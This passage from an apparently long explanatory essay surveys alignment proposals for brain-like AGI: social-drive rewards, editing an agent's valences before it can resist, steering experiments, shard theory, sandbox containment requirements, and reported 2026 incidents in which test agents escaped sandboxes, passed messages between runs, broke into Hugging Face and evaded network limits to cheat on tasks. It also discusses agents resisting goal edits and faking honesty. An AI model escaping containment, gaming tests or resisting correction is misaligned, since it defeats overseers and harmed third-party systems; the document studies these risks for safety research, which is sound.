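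Cannell accepts Byrnes's guess that a full description of the human reward function would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, so they disagree less than it may sound. For human social instincts, Byrnes expects about 30 separate innate reactions and supposes that Cannell expects about 5. Researchers might get close enough to 5 by thinking hard about existing neuroscience, but if there are 30, a designer who copied only the obvious ones could leave out those that restrain the others. Cannell replies that he doesn't expect to find the solution in the literature either. He sees much of the work as reconstructing these mechanisms and testing them on AI agents in simulated worlds.

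### Social drives in the reward function

Byrnes's own programme starts from the human drives that lead to compassion and a concern for others' opinions. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, the thirteenth post in his series, he gives examples of how such drives might work to illustrate the kind of algorithm researchers should look for. He doesn't claim that the examples are complete or accurate. "Symbol grounding" here means connecting fixed circuits to the right patterns in an unlabelled world-model, which is also the problem Cannell's matching is supposed to solve.

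*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* concentrates on two of these drives. With Sympathy Reward, an agent gets a positive reward when it thinks that someone it regards as a friend is feeling pleasure, and a negative one when it thinks they are suffering. Approval Reward applies when the friend is thinking about the agent itself, so the agent gets a reward for thinking that they are pleased with it. A much simplified version would be:

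reward = s × (how good the person seems to feel) + a × (how good the person seems to feel about the agent)

The designers choose s and a, which set the strength of each drive. Humans also have reversed versions that make it pleasant to see enemies suffer or to provoke them, and Byrnes would leave those out.

Suppose the robot has both drives and a man burns his hand on the stove. Fixed detectors react to his face and his cry, which signals to the reward function that the robot is attending to a person. The world-model activates its pattern for pain. If that pattern has a label, the reward function can read the label and return a negative number. The robot then becomes less likely to leave a pan handle sticking out. When the robot later brings him a cold cloth and he thanks it, the reward function detects that he is pleased with the robot and returns a positive number.

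Finding and labelling the emotion patterns is the hardest part. Byrnes considers giving the agent emotions of its own. It would learn patterns for them, and a fixed mechanism copied from the brain would connect those patterns to the emotions they represent. He currently leans toward letting the agent watch people, after which programmers would search its world-model for the patterns. He has little hope for writing the emotion concepts by hand, because the agent would still have to learn how each one relates to sights, sounds and situations.

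Byrnes describes no working system of this kind. Some of the parts are ordinary engineering, and he is confident that adequate detectors for human speech already exist. But after years of work he published only a sketch of his proposed brain circuit for these drives, and he says nobody has a comprehensive model of human emotions and moods. His claim that one mechanism underlies both sympathy and the desire for approval is therefore still a conjecture. An engineer could build both rewards even if the brain works differently, but human behaviour would then be much weaker evidence of how the agent would behave.

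The two drives have to restrain each other. Sympathy Reward by itself could lead a powerful agent to strap everyone to a table and give them heroin, because it would give them pleasure. Approval Reward is supposed to prevent this by making the agent want to respect people's preferences and follow their norms. Byrnes argues that some intermediate range of s should work, since the agent will pursue pleasure ruthlessly if s is high enough and sympathy will have no effect if s is close to zero. He concedes that nobody knows where that range is. It also doesn't follow that the same range would still be safe after the agent became much more capable.

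### Drawing the moral circle

An agent with these drives needs to apply them to the right beings, which Byrnes calls getting the right "moral circle". If the circle is too small, the agent may be as indifferent to some or all humans as most humans are to bacteria. If it is too large, the agent may look after teddy bears with resources it could have used to help people.

He thinks humans start with innate detectors for faces, ways of walking, speech sounds and soft touch. These reliably lead people to care about their families but not about bacteria. People differ on cases in between, such as flies, and someone who has always seen bees as little machines may start to care about them after reading a blog post or because her friends have started to.

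Better detectors would solve only part of the problem, because motivation also affects whom people empathise with. Thinking about someone's suffering is unpleasant, and people sometimes avoid the feeling by ignoring the sufferer or thinking of him as less than human. The robot could learn to do the same. When the man burns his hand, the robot can end the negative reward by helping him, but it can also leave the room or turn its attention to the dishes. If ignoring him takes less effort, the learning rule will favour that, and the drive meant to make the robot care could lead it to avoid thinking about certain people.

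Byrnes would have the detectors respond to people but not to animals, which would avoid some false alarms. The agent would then treat animals well to the extent that people wanted it to. He says people mostly do want this when it requires no sacrifice from them. Animals would therefore have little protection whenever treating them well meant giving up something people valued.

Approval Reward can fail in its own way, because people can approve of things that are not what they seem. If the programmer says "great" whenever the kitchen floor looks clean, the robot gets the same praise for pushing the crumbs under the fridge as for sweeping them up. Byrnes expects an agent to learn to seem honest before it learns honesty, because the impression it makes directly affects how people react next, and a predictive world-model will learn that quickly. Fear of being caught might restrain a weak agent,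 but a much more powerful one could make plans that have almost no chance of being discovered.

People sometimes behave well even when nobody can catch them, and Byrnes thinks this comes from pride in being a certain sort of person. He wants to produce that pride in an agent indirectly. His example is a man who loves wine, comes to admire other people who are enthusiastic about it, and then takes pride in being a connoisseur because those people would approve. Similarly, an agent with an innate dislike of confusion might come to admire people who explain things clearly and honestly, and then take pride in doing so itself. Byrnes admits that he is hazy about parts of the mechanism and the plan sounds convoluted, but it would give the agent a reason to be honest other than praise from the people around it.

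### Raising an AI in a loving family

Byrnes argues that raising an infant agent in a loving human family would not be enough to make it kind, even if children learn kindness from the people who raise them. He points to people who have raised wolves or chimpanzees from birth with all the affection they could give. These stories often end with somebody badly injured, because the animals still had the drives of a wolf or a chimpanzee despite their human upbringing.

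A family would have even less influence over what the robot with the sugar sensor values, because its reward function returns 0 for a hug, for praise and for a disappointed look. If the family gives it sugar whenever it helps with the dishes, it may learn to help and to notice when they are pleased. But it would value their pleasure only as a sign that sugar was coming, and if it found another way to get sugar, it would have no reason to care. A child responds differently because her reward function already makes other people's affection and disapproval matter to her. Programmers would have to build an equivalent response into the robot.

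This argument is weaker for language models, which can pick up kind habits by imitating text, but it applies fully to an agent that learns what to want from its rewards. For such an agent, Byrnes proposes combining suitable innate drives with suitable experience. David Jilk and colleagues made a similar suggestion in *Anthropomorphic Reasoning about Neuromorphic AGI Safety* (2017), in which researchers work out human social instincts and build them into the agent before giving it a loving family.

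The agent's experience would have to include live people. An agent could develop Sympathy Reward by watching videos, but Approval Reward depends on people reacting to the agent, which nobody in a recording does. Byrnes suggests ordinary conversation, in which a person asks the agent to solve a problem and is pleased when it does. The designers could use a video classifier to select the people whose approval counts.

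Even then, a good childhood might have only limited effect. Children who move to a distant city often drop habits that their parents worked hard to teach, because other habits suit them better there. An agent that keeps learning would likewise adjust to the world it ends up in, guided by its reward function. Byrnes thinks its childhood could still matter a lot if it took irreversible actions soon after that childhood ended, or rewrote its own code to preserve what it wanted at the time.

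## When and how should the intended goal be installed?

Designers could also wait until the agent has learned the right concept and then edit its value function to give that concept a very high valence. Byrnes offers this as a plan for "mediocre alignment". He has no strong reason to believe that it would work or that it would fail, but it is roughly what he would try if somebody published the algorithm for a dangerous brain-like AGI tomorrow.

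He explains the edit with an example about the moon. Suppose a teenager hears the person she most admires say that the moon is wonderful, and it makes a deep impression on her. She starts gazing at the moon and collecting cards with pictures of it, and she would volunteer as an astronaut. Her concept of the moon gained positive valence, which made every thought containing it more attractive, so nobody had to teach her these habits one by one.

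In Byrnes's simple model, a thought is a combination of concepts, and its valence is a weighted average of theirs. The weights depend on what the person is paying attention to:

valence of a thought = Σ (weight of each concept × valence of that concept)

These numbers are invented. When the teenager imagines a moon poster on her wall, "moon" has a weight of 0.5, "poster" 0.3 and "white circle on black" 0.2. Their valences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0, so the thought scores 0.05 + 0.06 + 0 = 0.11. If the valence of "moon" rises to 5, the thought scores 2.56, even though she likes posters no more than before.

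By this formula, she should also enjoy the thought of a villain blowing up the moon, since that thought contains the moon too. Byrnes suggests, though he is unsure about the details, that the thought has two steps, with the moon present in the first and absent in the second, and that the brain scores the change. Similarly, under the kitchen robot's learning rule, moving from a situation worth 5 to one worth 0 gives 0 + 0 − 5 = −5.

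For the robot, the plan has four steps:

1. Train the robot as if only its abilities mattered, until it understands what people mean by "human flourishing".
2. Find the activations (patterns of activity in its network) that stand for this concept.
3. Check that they really do.
4. Give the concept an extremely high valence, and set all other valences to zero or let them fade.

Byrnes chose human flourishing as his example partly because ordinary scenes can show it. He has no clear picture of what the world would look like under "coherent extrapolated volition", a philosophical proposal that an AI should do roughly what humans would want if they knew more and thought better. An agent would have trouble matching its plans to a goal that is so hard to picture.

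### The gap in which the edit must happen

The programmers can't make the edit until they can identify the concept, and they must make it before the agent is both able and willing to stop them. Byrnes hopes they can identify the concept long before the agent starts to copy itself elsewhere or disguise its thoughts.

A hypothetical schedule shows how the programmers could miss this gap. In a two-week (336-hour) training run, the concept becomes identifiable at hour 200, and the agent can and will resist from hour 255. Once a day, the programmers save a copy of the agent and search it for the concept while training continues. Each search takes 20 hours, including checks. The copy from hour 192 predates the point when the concept is identifiable, but the search of the copy from hour 216 succeeds at hour 236, 19 hours before the agent would resist. If the programmers saved a copy only every two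 days, the first useful one would be from hour 240, and they would finish searching it at hour 260, five hours too late.

To be sure of success, they need:

length of the gap > interval between searches + time per search

The gap here is 55 hours. Daily searches need at most 44, but searches every two days may need 68.

The agent also keeps changing while the programmers search the copy, so they would have to confirm that the pattern they found there still has the same meaning in the agent itself.

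They could pause training during each search, so that the search used up none of the gap. But nine daily searches would add 180 hours, so the edit would come 396 hours after the start. A competitor who never paused would have finished the run by then.

In practice, nobody would know when the agent had learned the concept or when it had become able to resist having the goal installed. A failed search for the concept could mean that the agent lacked it or that the programmers had overlooked it, and an agent that could resist might not reveal this. A good sandbox would widen the gap between the two events by delaying the agent's ability to resist, and passive learning might widen it by helping the agent learn the concept sooner.

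Editing the agent's goal as early as possible has its own drawback, because a young agent's concept of flourishing may be little more than people smiling. The programmers could plan a second edit for later, but the agent would judge it by the values the first edit gave it. If the agent expected the second edit to lead to fewer smiles, it would have a reason to resist.

### Finding the right activations

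Byrnes suggests letting the agent watch videos and noting which activations occur when somebody says "human flourishing". He acknowledges that these activations might instead represent a person saying the words, or a person saying them in a video. The programmers would therefore have to study when the candidate pattern is active and what it connects to. A silent film of healthy friends enjoying a meal would be a useful test, because it shows flourishing without words.

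Researchers already use similar controls on language models. *Negative Before Positive* tests whether models respond to whether news is good or bad, or only to particular words. When the researchers kept the topic the same but changed the news from good to bad, the models' internal responses changed sign, whereas a detector of topic alone would have responded the same way both times.

Byrnes would also like to train a separate detector for every word in the dictionary, about 30,000 of them. The detectors would show programmers what the agent was thinking about without influencing it. He hopes, but doesn't claim to know, that they would increase the computation needed by about 1 per cent.

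*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, uses a newer method called the Jacobian lens. According to the blog post *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens identifies the concepts a model is ready to put into words by measuring each activation's average causal effect on later outputs across many contexts. This could shorten the search for a concept in an agent that speaks, but it would probably be less useful for concepts that the agent uses without mentioning them.

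### Detecting a concept and acting on it

The best evidence on whether an edit would change behaviour comes from "steering" experiments on language models. Researchers find a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a concept, then push the activity along that direction while the model runs. Work from 2026 shows that a direction that is excellent for detecting a concept can still be poor for changing behaviour.

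In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked a small language model, Gemma 2-2B-it, about real places and invented ones such as "Norlandia". From the fifth layer on, a simple classifier could perfectly separate the real places from the invented ones. But when the researchers pushed the model's activations along a direction that also separated them perfectly, the model refused less often and made up more answers. Pushing along a second detection direction, built from the model's output vocabulary, reduced made-up answers from about 70 to 40 per cent. This second direction was at an angle of about 83 degrees to the direction that produces refusals, close to a right angle.

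Turning the push 15 degrees from the detection direction toward the refusal direction worked better. The model then refused 73 and 60 per cent of the time on two new sets of questions about invented things, and wrongly refused 1.8 per cent of questions about real things. For a formatting behaviour, by contrast, a single direction both detected the behaviour and controlled it completely. Galeone and colleagues also found that the angle between the two directions does not predict which behaviours can be steered.

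The direction that best detects whether a sentence is true can differ from the direction that makes a false sentence look like a true one. Suppose a network represents each sentence with two numbers, and both are on average 1 higher for true sentences than for false ones. Among sentences that are all true or all false, the first number has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 0.25, and the two vary independently. The best detector weights each number by the difference in averages divided by that number's variance, which gives weights of 0.25 and 4. It therefore relies almost entirely on the second number, which is less noisy. But to make a false sentence look like a typical true one, a researcher would have to raise both numbers by the same amount.

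Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, tested a range of directions between these extremes in three models, comparing them at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was closer to the plain difference between the averages than the best detector was in 59 of the 60 combinations of model, layer and concept tested.

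They also used steering to make models admit ignorance. It raised a model's rate of saying "I don't know" by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions the model had answered wrongly and inconsistently, but by only 2 to 5 points on confident errors. If an agent's early preferences resist steering as confident errors do, an edit might work best where the agent has no settled preference yet, but nobody has tested that.

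Sadeghi and Becker transferred detectors from one model to another using a map fitted on neutral text, and the detectors kept 81 to 91 per cent of their above-chance accuracy. Programmers might therefore be able to label a concept carefully in one training run and find it quickly in the next, even though the second agent stores it differently, which could help with the schedule for installing the goal. Steering directions transferred less well than detectors in 11 of 12 pairs of models, although nine of the pairs were inconclusive by Sadeghi and Becker's criteria.

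It is also hard to know how strong an edit should be. *RAPTOR* (2026) reports median steering strengths of about 4 to 12, depending on the task, but a maximum of 249. The researchers counted an edit as successful if their own detector then gave the desired reading, which does not establish that the model's behaviour changed. However, a separate test on sentiment showed control over the text.

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to raising a valence. The researchers found internal patterns for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's summary describes a list of 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping to defraud elderly people, and the emotion patterns strongly predicted which of these the model preferred. When the researchers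 added such a pattern while the model was reading an option, its preference for that option shifted. This suggests that something like valence exists in a language model and affects its choices. But they added the pattern only while the model read, so the experiment shifted a momentary preference and did not install a lasting goal.

Steering changes the activity in the model's network, whereas Byrnes's edit would change how much the agent likes a thought. This only requires the value function to recognise the concept, so the gap between detection and control might matter less. But the planner then searches for plans that score well, so the agent could choose plans that satisfy the detector and have little to do with the concept. With the detector from the two-number example, a plan that raised only the second number by 1 would score 4, almost as much as the 4.25 for a plan that raised both.

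Byrnes thinks the agent would not make itself falsely believe that everyone is flourishing, because it would judge that plan by its current values. Similarly, someone who loves the moon would not trick herself into mistaking a paper circle on her ceiling for it. A reader objected that people do this kind of thing all the time. For example, they say they value peace and harmony but often just avoid conflict, which makes it harder to resolve. Someone who had only ever known the moon as a white circle might well protect the paper. Byrnes's answer applies only if the value is already attached to the right concept, so the check in step 3 still has to succeed.

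### The first-person problem

Videos can teach an agent what deception is, but they show other people deceiving each other. Programmers might find the pattern for "Alice deceives Bob" and give it a strongly negative valence, wanting the agent to dislike being deceptive itself. The agent might instead come to dislike anybody being deceptive and try to control everyone to prevent it, in which case Byrnes would want it shut off before it escaped. It is difficult to turn examples of others' conduct into preferences about the agent's own conduct, and Byrnes calls this difficulty the first-person problem.

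The programmers could let the agent act and label its actions, but this is dangerous, and the labels would not pick out honesty. Suppose the robot makes 100 statements to its programmers. Ten are lies, and the programmers catch four and label those "bad". The robot's world-model has one entry for "I am lying" and another for "they catch me lying". By the correlation formula used for matching proxy signals, the label's correlation with being caught is 1, and its correlation with lying is:

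(100 × 4 − 4 × 10) / √(4 × 96 × 10 × 90) ≈ 0.61

Being caught would acquire the negative valence. If the programmers got better at detecting lies and caught all ten, both correlations would be 1, and the labels would not favor either entry. The robot would then behave honestly, but it might start lying as soon as it found a lie they could not detect.

The same difficulty affects the concept "I am being corrigible and helpful", where "corrigible" means willing to accept correction. Without excellent tools for reading the agent's thoughts, programmers could find this concept only by catching the agent being sincerely helpful, which looks the same from the outside as pretending. This is one reason Byrnes chose human flourishing, which other people can demonstrate.

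He has no complete solution. Programmers might work out how the world-model represents the agent itself and combine that with the concept of deception. Studying human social instincts may also help, since a person who sees all her friends wearing green lipstick may start wanting to wear it herself. He also thinks an agent that wanted both to be honest and to avoid getting caught might be good enough.

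Byrnes wants early AGIs to have first-person preferences, meaning preferences about their own part in events. An agent that minded causing harm much more than it minded harm from other causes would probably be cautious and do nothing when in doubt. Some readers may prefer an agent that cares only about results, since people's concern with their own part in events leads to disputes over credit and blame.

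### What happens to the old preferences

By the time of the edit, the robot has spent days learning to value sugar and whatever else it was rewarded for. The programmers could set all those valences to zero, but then the robot might neglect to recharge its battery. Byrnes thinks a real agent probably needs some valence attached directly to useful habits, although one that knew everything could work out that it had to recharge to help anyone. He would therefore let the old valences fade while the agent learned new ones for things that contribute to flourishing.

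During the fade, the old preferences still affect the agent's choices. If "jar of sugar" starts at 5 and loses 10 per cent of its valence each day, it is still at 2.4 after a week. The programmers would also have to switch off the sugar reward, or the learning rule would restore the jar's valence after a few visits. But if every reward were 0, the rule would also lower the valence of the new goal at each step. With a valence of 10 and a discount of 0.9, staying in a flourishing household gives 0 + 9 − 10 = −1, so the programmers would have to hold the valence of flourishing fixed.

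The new valences bring a further risk, because the agent's code does not distinguish between means and ends. Byrnes expects a means to end up with less valence than the end it serves, so he hopes the agent would still choose flourishing when it reflected on what it wanted. The additive model gives some reason to doubt this. Suppose flourishing has a valence of 10 and "gaining influence" has acquired a valence of 9. A plan that is all about gaining influence scores 9. A plan to help a neighbour, in which flourishing has a weight of 0.5 and the rest is neutral, scores 5. The agent would choose influence, even though flourishing has the higher valence.

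### A concept that changes

Even a correct edit attaches value to what Byrnes describes as a fuzzy bundle of associations. In ordinary life, the parts of "human flourishing" mostly go together, but a powerful agent could consider plans that separate them. It might prevent society from changing, because change would make people a worse match for its concept. It might replace people with a video game full of cheerful characters, if that matched the concept better than anything it could do with real people. As its world-model grew, the fixed valence might also end up attached to something unrelated.

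Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, uses the term "concept extrapolation" for the task of extending a concept sensibly to such new cases. Byrnes divides it into noticing that the concept is breaking down and deciding what to do then. He is cautiously optimistic about the first. A fairly simple program could watch for signs of trouble, such as:

- a wide spread in the value function's estimates;
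- detectors that used to agree and now diverge;
- a prediction error that flips between positive and negative as the agent considers different sides of a plan;
- a world-model in a state that it considers very improbable.

The simplest response is conservatism, in which the program gives any doubtful plan a negative valence. But if the agent simply adds up its judgements, it will approve a plan that scores −5 for honesty, −3 for low impact and +50 for solar cell design, because the total is 42. Byrnes prefers minimum standards for safety, or strongly diminishing returns, so that success at the task cannot make up for dishonesty.

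An agent that sometimes froze when unsure could still do useful research, as long as nobody relied on it in an emergency. But if it always froze, its programmers would probably make it less and less conservative until it did something useful, and the remaining caution might not be enough.

Alternatively, the monitoring program could stop the agent and ask people to judge the case, but they might be unable to interpret the billions of activations they would be looking at. An agent that wanted to ask for guidance could explain the case much better, as a helpful colleague would. But the concept of "asking for guidance" can also fail in some cases. For example, the agent might ask a leading question or ask a supervisor who is drunk.

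Researchers disagree about whether an agent that wants to be helpful would correct errors in that desire. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in 2017 that it would, because a helpful agent would want to change itself in the ways people preferred. Byrnes doubts this because the agent's idea of what it means for people to want something could drift. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI risk, expects powerful agents to care about outcomes in ways that conflict with accepting correction. Byrnes thinks an agent could both care about outcomes and want to be helpful, but he leans toward doubting that its helpfulness would extend safely to new situations.

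### Forming the value early

In 2022, Alex Turner proposed forming the right value while the agent is still simple, then letting the agent protect it. His test case was an AI that makes a lot of diamonds. In his story the AI also kills everyone, but he counts the training as a success because the aim was only to give an AI a value its trainers chose.

The agent first learns to predict recorded data, which should give it a concept of diamonds, and then imitates people, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. The trainers then reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching a sapphire, another shiny object or five chairs put in the diamond's place. Turner argues that the agent does not yet know about its training, so it cannot deliberately behave as the trainers want in order to protect some other goal. Apart from a rule that refers to diamonds, few simple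 rules would get all of these cases right.

The tasks then get harder and include mazes and simulated chess, but each ends with a diamond and a reward. Turner calls a learned influence on the agent's decisions a "shard". The diamond shard contributes to every success, so training strengthens it more than the others. Eventually, the agent understands how training changes it. It predicts that it will make fewer diamonds if it stops caring about them, so it protects its values, for example by returning to an earlier copy of itself after a harmful update. Byrnes's AGI that wanted to cure cancer resisted its programmer for the same reason, but here the trainers rely on that resistance.

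Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where researchers first posed the problem of building a diamond maximiser, criticised the proposal. He argued that training focused on diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot, while training that required real thought would reward other internal goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. The agent might also come to value glittering things, or being near diamonds. When it reflected on its conflicting shards, small details could decide which ones survived. Similarly, a person may loudly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only faint unease about it, yet stop because of that unease once she thinks it over.

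Turner replied that mazes and chess do require thought, and that he had never meant diamonds to be the agent's only value. He agreed that the agent might learn the wrong proxy and called this one of his main worries, but thought trainers could overcome it with fairly simple measures. As for reflection, he argued that an agent that decides mainly by counting diamonds would reject any plan to become an agent that does not make diamonds.

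That reply assumes the diamond shard controls the agent when it reflects. One commenter expected the shards most closely tied to planning, such as a drive for power or for doing science, to have the advantage. The commenter thought a liking for diamonds might become like an urge to eat ice cream, which a person has but does not build her life around. Turner acknowledged that the question needs much more work, including a mathematical theory of how such coalitions of values behave. He also thought researchers could test the early steps on existing systems by checking whether the intended concept and shard form at all.

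Training an agent to value human flourishing this way would be harder. Trainers can replace a diamond with a sapphire, but it is much harder to stage a household that resembles a flourishing one in every respect except that its members are not flourishing. Turner expected that it would be harder to explain how training could instill human values, but still possible.

Turner's approach avoids the narrow gap in Byrnes's schedule, but it makes early mistakes harder to fix. Byrnes would like an agent to accept changes to its desires if they are bad and resist changes if they are good. An agent trained Turner's way would resist in both cases. If it had learned to value glittering things, its trainers would have to notice before it understood its training well enough to stop them from changing this.

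## How secure must a training sandbox be, and how secure are today's?

Every plan for installing the intended goal needs a period in which the agent learns a great deal but can't yet do serious harm. A sandbox is supposed to provide that period. It can cut the agent off from other computers, and let it read its training data but not the passwords stored alongside. It can cap processor time and memory so that the agent can't run extra copies of itself. It can also limit the agent's contact with people, who might otherwise act on its behalf.

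These limits apply only to software. A sandbox around the kitchen robot's program would stop it from emailing a neighbour, but the robot could still pull a pan off the stove with its gripper. Its programmers would also need to train it in a bare, locked room or in a simulated kitchen where nothing real can burn.

### What a secure container has to do

In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy asked how researchers could test an AGI whose abilities and motives they didn't know. Testing is the main way to find out whether such a system is dangerous, but the test itself may be dangerous.

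Their example is an AGI that wants only a high score in Super Mario Brothers. This agent would treat a bug in the game as a feature of its world. Human players have already used such bugs to run their own code inside the game, which lets them set the score to the largest number the game can store. An agent that did this and collected the reward might look for similar bugs in the software running the game, and then in the server. It might not learn that the internet exists until it had got out. The example suits an infant agent well because the agent doesn't need to want to escape or have any concept of an outside world.

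Babcock and colleagues list six requirements for a container:

- It blocks every unintended way in or out. This includes the internet, but also radio interference from the hardware and anything an agent could store during one test and find during the next.
- It protects logs and debugging tools, so that researchers see the computation the agent is really performing.
- It has reliable tripwires, which are automatic checks that halt the agent if something goes wrong. The agent can't remove them or study them in detail.
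- It makes runs reproducible, so that researchers can repeat a strange result and investigate it.
- It allows a secure reset, which returns the hardware to a clean state after each test.
- It prevents separate experiments from passing information to each other.

Disconnecting the computer from the internet meets only part of the first requirement. It doesn't stop an agent from falsifying its test results or leaving something behind in the hardware. In 2016, no available software met all six requirements. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy reported in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) that every major sandboxing product they examined had had critical flaws within the previous two years.

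They therefore recommended several different barriers, one behind another. Suppose each of three barriers has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a flaw that the agent finds. If the flaws are independent, the chance that the agent gets through all three is 1 in a million. But if all three let the agent reach the same service, and that service has a 1 in 100 chance of containing such a flaw, the chance of escape is about 1 in 100.

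The risk also grows with the number of training runs. A sandbox with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in each run has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in 10,000 runs.

An agent could also escape by persuading people to release it. In role-playing experiments, Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AGI and persuaded people playing its gatekeepers to release him, even though they had money at stake. Babcock and colleagues concluded that researchers should not hold open-ended conversations with an untrusted AGI above a certain level of intelligence, and that above a still higher level they should handle even its log files with great care.

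Both papers divide containment into light, medium and heavy. The 2016 paper distinguishes the levels by how much they burden developers. The 2017 guidelines reserve "heavy" for containment that developers could trust to hold even a superintelligence.

| Degree | Burden on developers | Examples in the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Small, like using a software library | Firewalls, software sandboxes, virtual machines (simulated computers inside a real one) |
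| Medium | Noticeable, but costs stay within the same order of magnitude | Independent real-time supervision, specialised hardware |
| Heavy | Severe | A few shuffled yes-or-no answers as the only output, computation on encrypted data, a data centre in a very inaccessible place |

In 2016, Babcock and colleagues thought light containment was enough for the research being done at the time, and that developers were unlikely to accept stricter containment.

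### Why an imperfect sandbox may be enough

Byrnes asks for much less than heavy containment, because his sandbox is for an infant AGI whose motives and understanding are still changing, not for a superintelligence. In *Conclusion*, he says he doesn't know whether a perfectly secure sandbox is realistic. But the sandbox only has to contain the agent until the designers have given it a motive to stay inside, so any improvement in security is worth having.

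In the hypothetical schedule for installing a goal, the programmers had 55 hours to find the concept before the agent would resist, which was too short for searches every two days. Suppose the agent can resist effectively only by copying itself to an outside computer, and a better sandbox delays this by 45 hours. The programmers then have 100 hours, which is long enough for searches every two days. The sandbox is therefore secure enough, even though the agent could break out of it afterwards.

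Byrnes also argues that even if good sandboxes already exist, future programmers may not use them, and he wants to plan "under deeply cynical assumptions" about how motivated and skilled they will be. The sandbox would have to be easy to use, have every feature that programmers might want, work with the way they actually train large models, and slow them down only negligibly. He gives this research programme three stars out of five, mostly because he doesn't know much about the subject. Babcock and colleagues similarly worried in their guidelines that a researcher might get around a limitation of the container by breaking something essential to its security.

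In the guidelines, Babcock and colleagues also agree with Byrnes that containment is temporary. They accept some writers' argument that nobody could confine a superintelligence for long. They want containers so that researchers can safely develop agents that learn human values and accept correction, because such agents would no longer need containing.

This argument assumes the agent stays too weak to escape until its goal is in place, and can learn what it needs inside the sandbox. It also assumes that the designers can tell whether they have installed the right goal. If they attach the value to the wrong concept and don't notice, they may release an agent that still needs a sandbox, or keep a much more capable one in a sandbox built for an infant.

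### Does computability theory rule containment out?

In 2021, Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* that no general procedure can decide whether a program will harm people. Their proof relies on Turing's 1936 result on the halting problem, which showed that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

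Suppose somebody did have a perfect harm checker. For any program T and input I, they could write a new program that does two things:

1. Run T on I, in a way that can't hurt anyone.
2. If T stops, do something harmful.

The new program causes harm if and only if T stops, so the harm checker could be used to determine whether T stops. Since this would work for every T and I, it would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So no perfect harm checker exists.

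The theorem rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every possible program, but it doesn't rule out showing that a particular program is safe. A program that adds two numbers and stops, for example, is plainly harmless. Engineers can also restrict the programs they accept. If they require every program to stop within an hour, a checker can test whether T does so by running it for an hour. Or they can use a checker that sometimes answers "don't know" and refuse to run any program that gets this answer. This would block some harmless programs, but it need not let any harmful ones through.

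A sandbox can also work without anyone predicting what the agent will do. If a computer has no connection to the outside, its programs can't send an email, whatever they compute. A proof about the container is therefore more promising than one about the agent, especially an infant agent, which keeps changing as it learns. The proof would still cover only the ways out that people had thought of. Babcock and colleagues point out that even a program written in a safe programming language can sometimes corrupt a computer's memory through a hardware fault.

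### How barriers failed in 2026

In 2026, two leading AI companies disclosed that their agents had reached systems they were not supposed to access. The agents were language models trained on human text, and they already had human concepts such as permission and cheating. The incidents are therefore evidence about how well agents are contained, but not about how an agent would behave before it had learned such concepts.

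The most serious incident began in July, while OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well two of its models could exploit flaws in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, according to its August technical report on the incident. The models were supposed to work in isolation, but on 8 July they reached the internet and began looking for solutions to the test problems. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran their own code on its live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day that the activity was probably connected to the break-in.

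Warning signs had been appearing for weeks. In May, some agents in training whose tasks required files they couldn't get began leaving requests for each other in an internal service that supplied software packages. This violated Babcock and colleagues' sixth requirement, that separate experiments should not communicate. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to the test but advised that it need not be stopped. On 4 July, the agents' activity put the service out of action. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the flaws it knew about, and resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day, the agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report shows that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

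OpenAI attributes the break-in to the agents cheating to pass the test. No model had solved 198 of its 898 problems, and some of those 198 may be impossible. They made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the problems the agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI shut down the research model responsible for most of the activity and removed the package service from its research environment. It also put risky programs in stronger virtual machines and added a second, independent layer of network restrictions.

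On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models didn't have to break out of the test environment, because the outside company running the tests had left the internet connection open by mistake. The models had been told they had no internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. A letter from the office of US Rep. Casar notes that, by Anthropic's account, the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

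Anthropic paused its outside security tests and, for several weeks, some of its riskier reinforcement learning. It built a monitor that blocks an apparent escape attempt before the agent can carry it out, ends the task and alerts a person. It now asks outside testers to check the sandbox before every test and make sure each problem has a solution. It also asks them to have the model try to break out beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access.

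OpenAI had another incident on 20 September, after it had strengthened its sandboxes. According to the company's report, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in training had to identify the author of a blog post using an offline copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. But the automatic shutdown didn't work, and the run continued until someone stopped it by hand, about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

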